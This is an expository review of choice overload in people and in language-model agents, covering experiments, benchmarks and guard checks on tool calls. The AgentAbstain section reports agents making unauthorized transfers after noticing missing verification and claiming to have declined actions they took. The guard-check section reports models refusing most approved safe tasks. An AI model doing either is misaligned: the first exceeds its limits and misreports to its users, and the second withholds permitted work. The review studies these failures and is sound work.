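The problem is worse if most of the added options are unpopular. Suppose 23 of the 24 jams are gooseberry varieties, which only 10% of people like, and the other is strawberry, which everyone likes. A random set of six leaves out the strawberry jam three times in four, and then only 10% of shoppers buy. With the full set, all of them should buy. Even if half are so overwhelmed that they leave with nothing, the full set outsells a small set without strawberry by five to one.

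Dean and colleagues propose comparing the large set with many of its subsets. If people take the default more often from the full set than from at least one subset, they are overloaded. A stricter version assumes that each person has a fixed ranking of the options, then calculates the highest default rate for the full set that is consistent with people's choices from the subsets. Suppose each of three jams sells to 20% of shoppers when offered alone, and any two together sell to 40%. The jams must then appeal to different people, so all three together should sell to at least 60%. If only 50% buy, the stricter test detects overload, but a comparison with the subsets doesn't.

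They tried both tests on 1,832 people, who chose between amounts of money written as sums in words, such as "four minus two minus one plus seven". The default was stated simply as seven points, worth $3.50. Of the 12 other options, two were worth more than the default, one was worth the same and nine were worth less. Everyone chose once from the full set and nine times from small sets, which contained the default and one or two other options.

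People kept the default 71% of the time in the small sets and 22% in the full set. This drop doesn't rule out overload, because 55 of the 78 possible small sets contained nothing better than the default, so keeping it was usually right. In five of the small sets, people kept the default significantly less often than in the full set, even after a strict correction for 78 comparisons. Applied to the small-set data, the stricter test implied that at most about 10% of people should have kept the default in the full set, less than half the actual 22%.

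Dean and colleagues had expected overload only in the full set, but their results suggest that it began with just two options besides the default. They chose the task because it was likely to cause overload, so their experiment shows that the usual test can miss the effect, but it doesn't show how common the effect is. They found no overload when they applied their tests to an earlier experiment with lotteries, in which the default was obviously worse than the alternatives.

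### Rival explanations

One explanation of choice overload is that people infer something from the number of options. A shopper might guess that a store with 24 jams stocks many for unusual tastes, which would make any one jar less likely to suit the shopper. Another is that people put off difficult decisions because they dislike making them or expect to regret them. A third is that people start looking but give up before they find anything better than the default. In optimal search theory, giving up can be sensible if each check takes more time or effort than the last, or if the first few options are discouraging.

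de Lara and Dean worked out how to tell these explanations apart by recording which options people look at, and in what order.

| | Inference from set size, or avoidance | Search that stops early |
|---|---|---|
| Why the default is more common in large sets | More people never start looking | More people start but stop too soon |
| If the first option better than the default comes late | No difference | People take the default more often |
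| If nothing is better than the default | People look at everything or nothing | Many people look at part of the set |

The search explanation has three variants, which make different predictions about when people stop. If people get tired, the chance that they have stopped by a given point should rise with the number of options they have seen and the quality of the best one, and depend on nothing else. If they decide in advance how many options to look at, what they find shouldn't matter. If they learn about the set as they go, a run of poor options should make them stop sooner.

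### An experiment that recorded the search

De Lara and Dean recruited 621 people online, 307 for the main experiment and 314 for a control group. Each person made ten choices from sets of 2, 11, 16 or 21 options, including a default worth six points, or $3. The other options were again sums written in words, but this time they were hidden. People pressed a button to uncover them one at a time in a fixed order, with a delay of about three seconds between options. They could stop at any point and choose anything they had uncovered.

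In the main experiment, the values in each set came from either a good or a bad distribution. Participants knew both distributions and that each was equally likely, but not which one they were facing. The first few values therefore gave them information about what the rest might be.

The table covers only the sets that contained something better than the default.

| Options in the set | Choices recorded | Kept the default without looking | Looked, then kept the default |
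|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 2% | 7% |
| 11 | 211 | 7% | 31% |
| 16 | 273 | 5% | 36% |
| 21 | 274 | 5% | 39% |

People kept the default 32 percentage points more often in the larger sets than in sets of two, but the share who kept it without searching rose by only four points. Failing to start a search can therefore explain only about an eighth of the overload. Most of it came from people who started searching but stopped before finding anything better than the default. The differences between 11, 16 and 21 options were not statistically significant.

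The other predictions of the search explanation also held. The later the first better option appeared, the more often people kept the default. When no option was better than the default, most people looked at some options but not all (59% with 11 options and 70% with 21).

De Lara and Dean then analyzed when people stopped. Each further option raised the probability that a person had stopped by about three percentage points, which is consistent with tiredness. People were also more likely to have stopped if the values they had seen so far suggested a bad set, which is consistent with learning, or if they had already found something better than the default. That last result rules out the idea that people decide in advance how many options to look at.

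The evidence for learning is weaker for the final choice. De Lara and Dean compared sets in which the first option better than the default appeared at the same position but the earlier values differed. People kept the default more often when the early values were poor, but this was clear only after about eight options, when few sets were left to compare.

People in the control group knew that every set came from the same distribution, so they could not use early values to predict later ones. Overload was smaller in this group, but this was because more people kept the default in sets of two. Poor early values also had much less influence on when people stopped.

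The design may make avoidance look rarer than it is. Pressing a button once takes little effort, and someone who uncovers a sum without working it out still counts as having started. The participants had also signed up to make choices for money. They could infer little from the number of options because, unlike a shopper who doesn't know how a store picked its jams, they knew how the experimenters had generated the values.

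### Shoppers who never start

In a much larger experiment, avoidance seems to have mattered more. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes research by Xiaoyang Long and colleagues on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. When a customer asked a seller about a product but didn't buy it within five minutes, an automated message recommended one to four products, always starting with the one the customer had asked about. More than 1.6 million people saw one of these messages.

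Purchases were highest with two products and fell with three or four, even though adding products removed no options. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of the fall to people who never began to search, and suggest these people expected to regret a wrong choice. Purchases fell more for expensive products and on workdays.

This is nearly the reverse of de Lara and Dean's result. A likely reason is that a shopper can ignore a message without consequence, whereas a paid participant has already agreed to make a decision. The head of purchasing is in between, because placing the order is part of the job, but they may have to put off opening a particular request from the agent.

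### Hard choices between two options

People also put off choices among very few options, where tiredness from a long search can't be the reason. *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit* (Gerasimou, 2026) cites an experiment in which doctors were willing to prescribe the only available drug for a condition. When a second drug was also available, some prescribed neither because they found it hard to decide between the two.

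Gerasimou's model makes the appeal of doing nothing depend on how closely matched the options are. Let $u(a) > 0$ be the strength of option $a$ in a set $A$. The probability of choosing $a$ is

$$\rho(a,A) = \left(\frac{u(a)}{\sum_{b \in A} u(b)}\right)^{p}, \qquad p > 1$$

These probabilities add up to less than 1 when there is more than one option, and the remainder is the probability of choosing nothing. With $p = 2$, the person behaves as if they evaluated the options twice, with some error each time, and chose one only if it came out best both times.

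A single option always wins both times, so the person takes it. With two equally strong options, the person chooses nothing half the time, and with ten, 90% of the time. But adding an eleventh option 90 times as strong as each of the others lowers this to 19%. Gerasimou calls this rise and fall a "roller-coaster".

In the model, every option is good enough to take if it were the only one, so the model can't describe a shopper who dislikes all the jams. It also can't easily account for de Lara and Dean's results, because their participants only had to compare amounts of money, and a larger amount is better once someone has worked out the sums. People seem to choose the default sometimes because they haven't found a good option, and sometimes because they have found several and can't decide between them. A shorter list helps with the first problem but may not help with the second, which arose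 even when there were only two drugs to choose from.

### How people shorten a list

People rarely evaluate every option in a large set. When they can freely explore gambles before choosing one, they gather more information in total from larger sets, but they examine a smaller share of the gambles and spend less effort on each.

In what economists call the *rational shortlist method*, a person uses one ranking to eliminate options and then another to choose among those that remain. Both steps can be reasonable and still lead to the default. Suppose a buyer looking for a valve prefers firm X, then Y, and would rather order nothing than order from Z, which is too expensive. On a first pass, the buyer drops Y because X sells the same valve for less, and drops X because Z offers a longer warranty. Only Z is left, so the buyer defaults to ordering nothing. Without Z, the buyer would have ordered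 from X.

Dean and colleagues found that people who shortlist like this could have produced the choices in their experiment, whereas people with fixed rankings could not. This only weakly supports the shortlist model, because the model is very flexible. It allows a population to choose the default 25% of the time from every small set and 75% of the time from the full one.

Voters seem to narrow long lists of candidates by whatever is easiest to see. *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (Haruhara, 2026) cites a survey experiment in Brazil in which people were more likely to vote for a candidate of their own race when there were 12 candidates instead of three. Other researchers have found that being near the top of the ballot helps a candidate more when the ballot is longer. But people in a polling booth may be in a hurry, so Haruhara examined a choice that voters can make at home over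 several days.

Before local elections in Tokyo, every household receives a pamphlet about the candidates, and a lottery determines where each candidate appears in it. Haruhara studied 165 of these elections from 1987 to 2023, with an average of 51 candidates. Candidates on the front page were about four percentage points more likely to win than those on the inside pages. Each additional candidate made the pamphlet longer, which increased this advantage by 0.32 percentage points. The back page's advantage didn't increase significantly.

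A lottery decides which candidates appear on the front page, so their placement has nothing to do with their merits. Haruhara didn't measure whether voters would have preferred someone else, but votes that depend on the page suggest that people are choosing less well. The evidence on whether longer lists make people abstain is mixed. In some elections, having more candidates was associated with more deliberately spoiled ballots, and in others with higher turnout. A long list may therefore lower the quality of people's choices without making them take the default more often.

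### Unhappy with the choice

Chernev and colleagues found that satisfaction, regret, putting off the choice and switching to another option later were equally good measures of overload. Scheibehenne and colleagues found no difference between experiments that measured satisfaction and those that measured choices. Both findings come from comparing experiments, so they don't show that people who feel bad about a choice have also chosen badly.

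People may be most satisfied when they choose from a medium-sized set. Madadi Asl, Hajian and colleagues (2024), in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice*, asked 240 students to rate and rank between 4 and 24 mugs, with 40 students for each of six set sizes. Satisfaction rose with the number of mugs and then fell. They propose that a few more options help people find a clear favorite, but that beyond some point people can't process the rest and become indifferent among them.

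The researchers measured satisfaction by asking students how strongly they agreed that, if they were buying a mug, they would have chosen the one they had ranked first. The students did not buy a mug and could not decline to choose one. The groups also differed in age. Of the students who saw four mugs, 72.5% were under 24, compared with 22.5% of those who saw 24 mugs, so differences between the students may explain some of the difference between small and large sets.

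## How do learned agents behave when options multiply, and how does that differ from people?

Agents built on language models choose less accurately from longer lists, as people do, and they often act when they should stop. They don't get bored, though, and they can read 160 options in a few seconds, so a company might give them long lists that people handle badly.

### From 5 candidates to 640

Lin and colleagues gave models questions with exactly one right answer and no way to decline. The table shows two of their larger tests: 1,000 HotpotQA questions and a version of the medical diagnosis task with 640 candidates.

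| Model | HotpotQA, 5 candidates | HotpotQA, 160 candidates | Diagnosis, 640 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 88.0% | 28.7% | About 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.3% | 62.2% | About 2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 99.3% | 91.2% | About 9% |

Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B are small models, and even Qwen3-30B is modest by current standards. The commercial model GPT-5.4 did much better on the diagnosis task. It was right 98.5% of the time with 5 candidates, 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. Random guessing among 640 candidates would be right about 0.16% of the time, so GPT-5.4 still did far better than chance. But just over half of its diagnoses with 640 candidates were wrong, and the test required it to give one every time.

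More reasoning didn't prevent the decline. Lin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B to reason step by step, criticize their own first answer, study worked examples, or compare options two at a time. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but accuracy still fell as the number of options grew.

The number of candidates also seems to matter more than the length of the text. Besides padding the prompts, Lin and colleagues made the wrong options wordier. With 160 candidates, this lengthened the prompt by about half, to 20,075 tokens, but it didn't consistently cause the decline that adding candidates did.

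### Why the right answer loses

For each candidate, Lin and colleagues calculated a score from the probability that the model would write that candidate's number as its answer. They subtracted the highest-scoring wrong candidate's score from the right candidate's score. As the number of candidates rose from 5 to 160 on HotpotQA, this margin fell from 1.97 to 0.80 for Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to −0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.75 to −0.45 for Phi-4-mini. A negative margin means that a wrong candidate scored higher than the right one.

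In the results for Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer's score fell sharply while the wrong candidates' scores changed little. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model becomes less confident in the right answer, rather than more confident in the wrong ones. But the scores don't settle this. The candidates' probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so adding candidates can lower the right answer's probability even if the model's assessment of it hasn't changed. Noise in the scores would also shrink the right answer's margin over the wrong ones, through the optimizer's curse.

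Order effects are harder to explain as noise. The right answers were spread evenly through the lists, so an unbiased model would make about 20% of its picks from the first fifth. With 160 candidates on the diagnosis task, Qwen3-30B made 46% of its picks from the first fifth, Phi-4-mini 69% and Llama-3.1-8B 81%. This bias grew with the length of the list. It persisted when Lin and colleagues numbered the candidates in reverse, so a bias toward low numbers can't fully explain it.

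They also inserted the right answer at different places among 80 HotpotQA candidates, keeping the wrong candidates fixed. Before inserting it, they found the wrong candidate that Llama-3.1-8B scored highest. The later the right answer came, the more often the model still chose that wrong candidate. Attention, the weight a model's internal calculations give to each part of the text, didn't explain this. Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly, and Phi-4-mini gave more to later candidates, yet both chose early ones too often.

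### Splitting or reshuffling the list

Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. In staged comparison, the model picks one candidate from each small group, and the winners go into new groups until one is left. In reshuffling, the model chooses from the whole list several times, in different random orders, and then chooses among its picks. They report that both methods raised accuracy by roughly 20 percentage points on HotpotQA and the diagnosis task when there were 160 candidates. The table gives their figures for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA.

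| Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the list | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Reshuffling | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Staged comparison | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 |

Staged comparison made far more calls than reshuffling but took less time, because many of its calls could run at once.

The benefit of reshuffling is uncertain. When Lin and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds, again using Llama-3.1-8B and 160 HotpotQA candidates, accuracy averaged 54.4%. That conflicts with the 76.5% in the table and is slightly worse than a single pass.

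Staged comparison can drop the right candidate in any round. Its 42 calls are consistent with groups of five, which would take 32 calls in the first round, then 7, 2 and 1. To be right 71% of the time after four rounds, the model must keep the right candidate about 92% of the time in each round. Groups of 10 or 20 worked better, perhaps partly because they need fewer rounds.

The purchasing agent could compare its 1,000 suppliers in groups of ten, using 111 calls over three rounds. This could reduce mistakes that come from reading a long list, but not errors in the suppliers' ratings.

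### Probabilities that depend on the list

An agent that defers below a set confidence level needs that level to mean the same thing whether the list of options is short or long. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option. They preregistered their hypotheses and made almost 300,000 calls to the model, in which it sorted short texts, such as bank customers' questions, by topic or purpose.

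For each text, the researchers measured the odds Jev gave the right label against the strongest wrong one. If a model scores every option independently, adding a third option leaves these odds unchanged. Jev's odds changed with every kind of option the researchers added, even an irrelevant news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability. The changes grew as the list got longer. When both labels were plausible and the added options were off-topic, the log odds typically shifted by 0.26 with four options, 0.68 with 32 and 1.02 with 255.

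A shift of 1.02 multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.8. If the model splits its probability 85% to 15% between two suppliers, such a shift could move the first supplier's share of their combined probability to as low as 67% or as high as 94%, without any new information about either firm. A company that sets an 85% threshold using lists of ten would need to test it again on lists of 1,000.

Jev's choices were more stable than its probabilities. Its accuracy on all texts fell only from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255. When Rajput and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, almost all of the dependence on the list disappeared, but Jev picked the right label less often. With 128 options, it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 84.9% when it saw the options as a list. A smaller model that scored options independently had nearly constant odds but lost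 accuracy faster as the list grew. Rajput and colleagues tested only one commercial product, and other models may behave differently.

### Shopping in a simulated market

In these tests the model was given all the available information, but a buyer usually has to ask for some of it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. One version has 100 customers and 300 Mexican restaurants. Each customer wants one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The buying agent searches, writes to restaurants, receives proposals and pays for one.

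A purchase at price $P$ gives the customer a utility of

$$U = V F - P$$

where $V$ is the value of getting everything they asked for, and $F$ is 1 if they get it all and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $V$ at twice the average price. A fully suitable meal at the average price therefore leaves the customer ahead by that price, a meal that lacks one required dish loses the whole price, and buying nothing gives zero.

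The search could return between three and 100 restaurants. When it returned 100 instead of three, the customers' total utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with its usual settings.

These totals don't separate agents that bought nothing from agents that bought the wrong meal. Suppose every customer choosing from the short list would get a suitable meal at the average price. A 44% fall could then mean that 44% of customers got nothing, or that 22% paid for an unsuitable meal. Only the first would be choice overload in the sense of taking the default more often.

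Most models wrote to only a few restaurants, no matter how many the search returned. In a talk about *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal attributes the lower utility to this lack of exploration. The paper's results complicate that explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to every restaurant it found and models that explored more did not generally do better.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that how the agents respond to proposals may be part of the problem. In a separate test, agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. GPT-4.1, the least extreme model, chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time in a version with building contractors. If an agent writes to more unsuitable restaurants, the first proposal is more likely to be a poor one.

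Simon's satisficing rule is to accept the first good enough offer, which can be sensible when waiting has a downside. It works badly if the agent accepts offers that don't meet the customer's requirements. When the search supplied only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility, so a good shortlist made up for much of the agents' weakness.

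A product's position on a page can also affect what an agent buys. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents eight products in two rows of four and randomly varied the products' positions, prices and ratings. All three models in the main test favored the top row, but they favored different columns. In a statistical model fitted to its choices, GPT-4.1 was almost nine times as likely to choose a product in the top left corner as an identical one in the bottom right. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle columns.

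Telling the agents to ignore position didn't significantly reduce its effect, and position still mattered when Allouah and colleagues replaced the web page with a plain list of product data. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a correction that suits one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Every page had eight products, so these results don't show whether longer lists make the bias stronger. Bansal and colleagues found almost no position bias in leading models when the search returned three identical businesses.

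### Do agents stop when they should?

AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests whether an agent recognizes that it shouldn't choose at all, which none of these experiments did. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change that makes acting wrong. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 draft and then write a briefing from it. In the version where the agent should stop, the file's own data give the year as 2024 but the official register lists 2025.

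An agent gets credit for a pair of task versions only if it acts in one and openly abstains in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25%. Liu and colleagues ran each task once on each of 17 models.

| Model | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
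| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The best score was 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at abstaining than at acting. Skill at one barely predicted skill at the other. If the two were independent, the average model would get both right in about 48% of pairs, close to the actual 45.7%.

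Newer models weren't consistently better at abstaining. Across recent generations, the Claude and Gemini families improved mainly because their abstention accuracy rose, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting but worse at abstaining. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5, date from the first half of 2026, and companies have since released stronger ones.

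Agents didn't become more careful when an action would change something. They refused in 63% of tasks that called for such an action and 62% of tasks that called only for information. Their failures fell into three groups:

- In 19.7% of the tasks where the agent should have abstained, it completed the task as if nothing were wrong.
- In 17.8%, it took no critical action but never said that it was declining, so the user might not know that the task was unfinished.
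- In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have declined.

The last kind is rare but especially harmful, because the user may believe nothing has happened. Some agents acted before they noticed the problem, as with the canceled flights, and others acted after noticing it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

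In tasks where the problem appeared only partway through, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information. Searching better for warnings wouldn't help such an agent, which needs to act on the ones it finds.

The benchmark doesn't include the number of options among its triggers, so a low score doesn't show that an agent would fail to stop when faced with 1,000 suppliers. A paired test could check this by keeping the order the same and changing only the length of the supplier register. The agent should abstain or defer on the long register only if its chance of choosing well there is below the threshold for acting.

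Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute agents' tendency to continue partly to how developers train and test them. Most benchmarks reward only a completed task. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets full credit, while an agent that stops to ask may run out of steps and get none. Some tests of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks the user's credit card details.

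### Checks before each tool call

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's remedy is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. The program makes three checks:

1. It confirms that the call includes every required field.
2. It confirms that the situation is what the agent assumes, retrying up to five times at half-second intervals.
3. It asks a separate language model whether the user has explicitly approved the action.

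If a check fails, the program blocks the call and reports what is missing. The separate model has no access to the agent's reasoning or instructions, so one misleading input is less likely to cause errors in both.

The study tested seven models on 120 simulated hazardous cases, where the agent should have stopped, and 24 safe tasks, where it had everything it needed. The table gives results for five of the models, first with no special instructions, then with a written instruction to be careful, and then with the three checks. The first figure in each cell is the share of hazardous cases that ended in a block or pause, and the second is the share of safe tasks that the agent completed.

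| Model | No instructions | Written instruction | Three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

Because of the written instruction, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected most approved actions even without the instruction. With the checks, each of the seven models stopped in 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous cases and completed 75% to 92% of the safe tasks. The safe-task percentages are rough because each task counts for about four percentage points.

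*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from three other checks, which look for invalid inputs, skipped tools and unnecessary calls. If a check finds a problem, it sends the agent feedback, and after two failed retries it blocks the call and alerts a person. With Claude Opus 4.5, the checks fixed 30 of the 151 failed tasks and caused 2 of the 429 successful tasks to fail.

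A large action space makes such checks harder to set up because, for each tool, someone has to specify the required fields, whether it needs approval and what the program should verify. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider this manageable for a fixed set of payroll tools. With hundreds of different endpoints, they expect it to become a governance problem that needs experts and people with the authority to set policy.

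Their checks examine the call that the agent proposes, not the alternatives it has ignored. A designer could add a rule about those alternatives, such as having the program block an irreversible valve order unless the agent's records show serious checks of the chosen firm and at least 19 others. This would stop the agent from ordering from the first firm that replies, but someone would still have to choose how many firms the agent must check.

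### The same game for people and models

*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) compares people and models on the same task, whereas most such comparisons combine different experiments. The researchers gave eight language models a text version of a game that others had already tested on people. The player chooses one of several baskets, which contain different numbers of prizes. The value of each prize is visible, but the numbers in the baskets are hidden. Revealing a number usually uses up two or three points, so the player has to decide how much to find out before choosing.

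The researchers then added *nudges*, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave the player free to choose anything. In one version, the game offered a particular basket as the default, and the player had to either accept it or decline and play on. This differs slightly from a default that takes effect when an agent does nothing.

| Share choosing the nudged basket | People | Models |
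|---|---|---|
| Same basket, not marked as the default | 51% | Mostly similar |
| Marked as the default | 88% | 89% to 100% |
| Suggested before the player starts | 37% | 62% to 99% |
| Suggested after the player has chosen | 34% | Mostly higher, but 13% and 15% for two models |

GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose the default every time. This was often sensible because the default was the basket with the most prizes. The default raised people's average earnings from 161 points to 175 and GPT-4o's from 163 to 180. Early suggestions were less useful, with people earning about 172 points and all the models earning between 137 and 159.

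People also distinguished better than the models between helpful and unhelpful nudges. When one type of prize was cheaper to look up, people were less likely to start with it if it was a poor place to start, while the models made this distinction much less. After seeing examples of people's games, some models gathered information more as people do, but the models were still more sensitive to nudges than people were.

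Without nudges, the models varied widely in how much they searched. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose a basket without revealing anything, while GPT-4o mini paid to reveal far too much. GPT-4o earned about as much as people did, but similar earnings can come from different ways of choosing. The game never had more than six baskets, and all the models are now old. The results therefore show that models and people can respond differently to the same presentation, but not how either responds as the number of options grows.

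### Comparing people and models

In this table, "matched" means that people and models did the same task. The other comparisons combine separate studies with different tasks and rewards, so the effect sizes aren't comparable.

| Measure | People | Models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the default in larger sets | 32 points more often with 11 to 21 options than with two | Not measured separately in these tests | None |
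| Stopping a search early | Often stop before finding anything better than the default | Often accept the first proposal | Inferred |
| Order effects | Candidates on a pamphlet's front page win more often, especially in long pamphlets | Early options gain an advantage that grows with the list | Inferred |
| Response to nudges | Strong | Usually stronger | Matched, with at most six options |
| Fatigue | More likely to stop after each further option | Worse results on longer tasks | Inferred |
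| Awareness of difficulty | Report more difficulty and frustration with larger sets | Smaller score margins, but often continue despite warnings | Inferred |

People and models both stop searching early, but with different results. In de Lara and Dean's experiment, people who gave up kept the default, whereas agents in the simulated market usually bought something. If the purchasing agent behaved like the market agents, it would err more often by placing a poor order than by failing to order. The difference may come from the tasks, however, because the market's designers told their agents to find and buy a suitable meal, while de Lara and Dean's participants already had a default worth $3.

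The similarity in order effects is stronger, because the advantage of an early position grew with the number of options for both voters and language models. The causes may still differ, since a voter may never read the inside pages of a pamphlet, whereas a language model processes the whole list before it answers.

Fatigue is the least exact of the comparisons between agents and people. In Naik and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.3 out of 100 on tasks with one round of tool calls and 51.2 on tasks with seven. Its score also fell from 78.2 with one available tool to 62.3 with seven. But the longer tasks were probably harder, and errors can build up without anything like tiredness. A tired buyer also needs rest, whereas a designer can start a new agent session for each group of suppliers, so that the last group gets the same treatment as the first.

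Lin and colleagues found shrinking margins, which may be a counterpart to people's reports of difficulty, but they didn't ask the models how confident they were or let them decline. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5.4's stated confidence would fall as fast as its accuracy did. If it stated 90% confidence at every list length, an 85% confidence threshold would let through all of its answers on the 640-candidate lists, and about half of them would be wrong.

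## What should be handed to a person, and can the person judge it?

Suppose a purchasing agent isn't confident enough to place the valve order, so four hours before the deadline it hands the decision and the whole register of 1,000 firms to the head of purchasing. At ten minutes per serious check, the head of purchasing can check only 24 firms, whereas the agent had time for 144. With the same figures as before, the best of 24 randomly chosen firms is worth about €19,500 more than an average firm. The agent would have done better to order from the top-rated firm without checking it, since that firm is worth €23,000 more than average.

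If the agent hands over only the 20 top-rated firms, the head of purchasing can check them all in 200 minutes, and the best of them is worth about €31,000 more than average. Someone with the full register could sort it by rating and get the same 20 firms, but the agent can do that in seconds. The full register is useful mainly to a person who knows something the ratings don't reflect, for example that a low-rated firm has just replaced its management.

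### What the person can correct

| What the agent hands over | What the person can correct | What they can't easily correct |
|---|---|---|
| The full register | Anything, given enough time | Errors in the hundreds of records they never open |
| A shortlist of 20 firms | The agent's choice among the 20 | The removal of the other 980 |
| One proposed order to approve | That order, by rejecting it | The agent's failure to propose a better firm |
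| A question about goals, such as whether delivery matters more than price | The standard by which the agent compares all 1,000 firms | Wrong facts about the firms |

If the head of purchasing rejects a proposed firm from a register of 1,000 without giving a reason, 999 remain. Ten answers about goals would leave about one firm if each answer halved the register, though real questions rarely divide a list so evenly.

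An answer about goals also doesn't correct bad data. If the register lists one valve at a price that is far too low, telling the agent that price matters most makes it more likely to order that valve.

### Asking about goals

An agent may not need to ask many questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on shopping and customer-service requests from simulated users, who revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. When allowed only one to three, they still earned 86% to 94% of the task reward they earned without a limit.

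The study also measures how much of the user's attention each question takes. A question costs

$$1 + e + w$$

where $e$ rises from 0 to 1 as the question gets harder to read, and $w$ rises from 0 to 1 as it becomes less worth asking. A question is worth asking if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. Asking the head of purchasing for a price that is on the register fails this test, but asking whether price matters more than delivery passes.

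The limits reduced the total cost by 36% to 73%. To check the measure, the researchers showed people pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When people thought one conversation took more effort, the measure matched their judgment 75% of the time. The models that asked the most questions did not generally gain the most from asking.

In these tests, a language model played users whose preferences were fixed from the start. A real buyer may not know what they want until they have seen some options, and a shortlist would then help more than a question.

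### Choosing from a narrowed set

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2026) tested shortlists on 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a firefighting game. Players tried to save as many tiles as possible on a ten-by-ten grid of forest where some tiles were on fire. On each turn they put out one burning tile, while the others could spread fire to their neighbors.

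An AI trained on the game scored every available action, and the system let the player choose only among those with scores close to the best. If $\tilde q(a)$ is the score of action $a$, rescaled so that the worst action gets 0 and the best gets 1, the player's choices were roughly

$$\{a : \tilde q(a) \ge 1 - \varepsilon\}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ the player had to choose the tile the AI ranked highest, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ they could choose any burning tile. Players did best at around $\varepsilon = 0.1$, where they performed about 30% better than people without support and 2.3% better than the AI alone, measured by how many tiles caught fire.

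The AI alone was much better than unaided players, so most of the 30% came from the AI, but the players added something too. This is probably because the length of the list depended on how clear the choice was. When one action scored far above the rest, the player couldn't pick a worse one. The player made the choice when several actions scored almost equally, which is when the AI's ranking was least reliable.

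With a list of 1,000 suppliers, the rescaling could let one very low score make the person's shortlist much longer. Suppose four firms score 10, 9, 8 and 6. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, only the first makes the shortlist. If the list also contains a firm that scores −40, all four make it, because the differences between them are now small compared with the whole range.

The best $\varepsilon$ depends on both the AI and the people, so a designer has to find it by trial. Straitouri and colleagues make this easier by adding a small random boost to every score except the highest, so that the sets change gradually as $\varepsilon$ changes. They prove that average results then change gradually too, and that the limit on how fast they change doesn't depend on the number of actions. A search can therefore skip values close to one that did badly:

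1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into two halves, and have people play several games at the midpoint of each.
2. Drop any interval with an average clearly below the best.
3. Split the remaining intervals in half, play more games in each, and repeat.

On the study's data, this search came closer to the best setting than an even search over 100 values with the same number of games. But it still needs a lot of data. One run shown in the study had a budget of 30,000 games, and a company that places 200 orders a month would take more than 12 years to collect as many results. The company would have to do most of its tuning on simulated buyers, much as the researchers used simulated players to decide which values to concentrate on.

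The study covers one simple game, and players could never choose outside the set, even if the AI had removed the right action.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier randomized trial in which 450 people labeled objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or names in sentences, with 10 or 20 labels to choose from. Some got no help, some saw a model's top three labels, and some saw conformal prediction sets, which are longer when the model is less certain. People were free to ignore the lists. In each task, the two kinds of list contained the right label about equally often.

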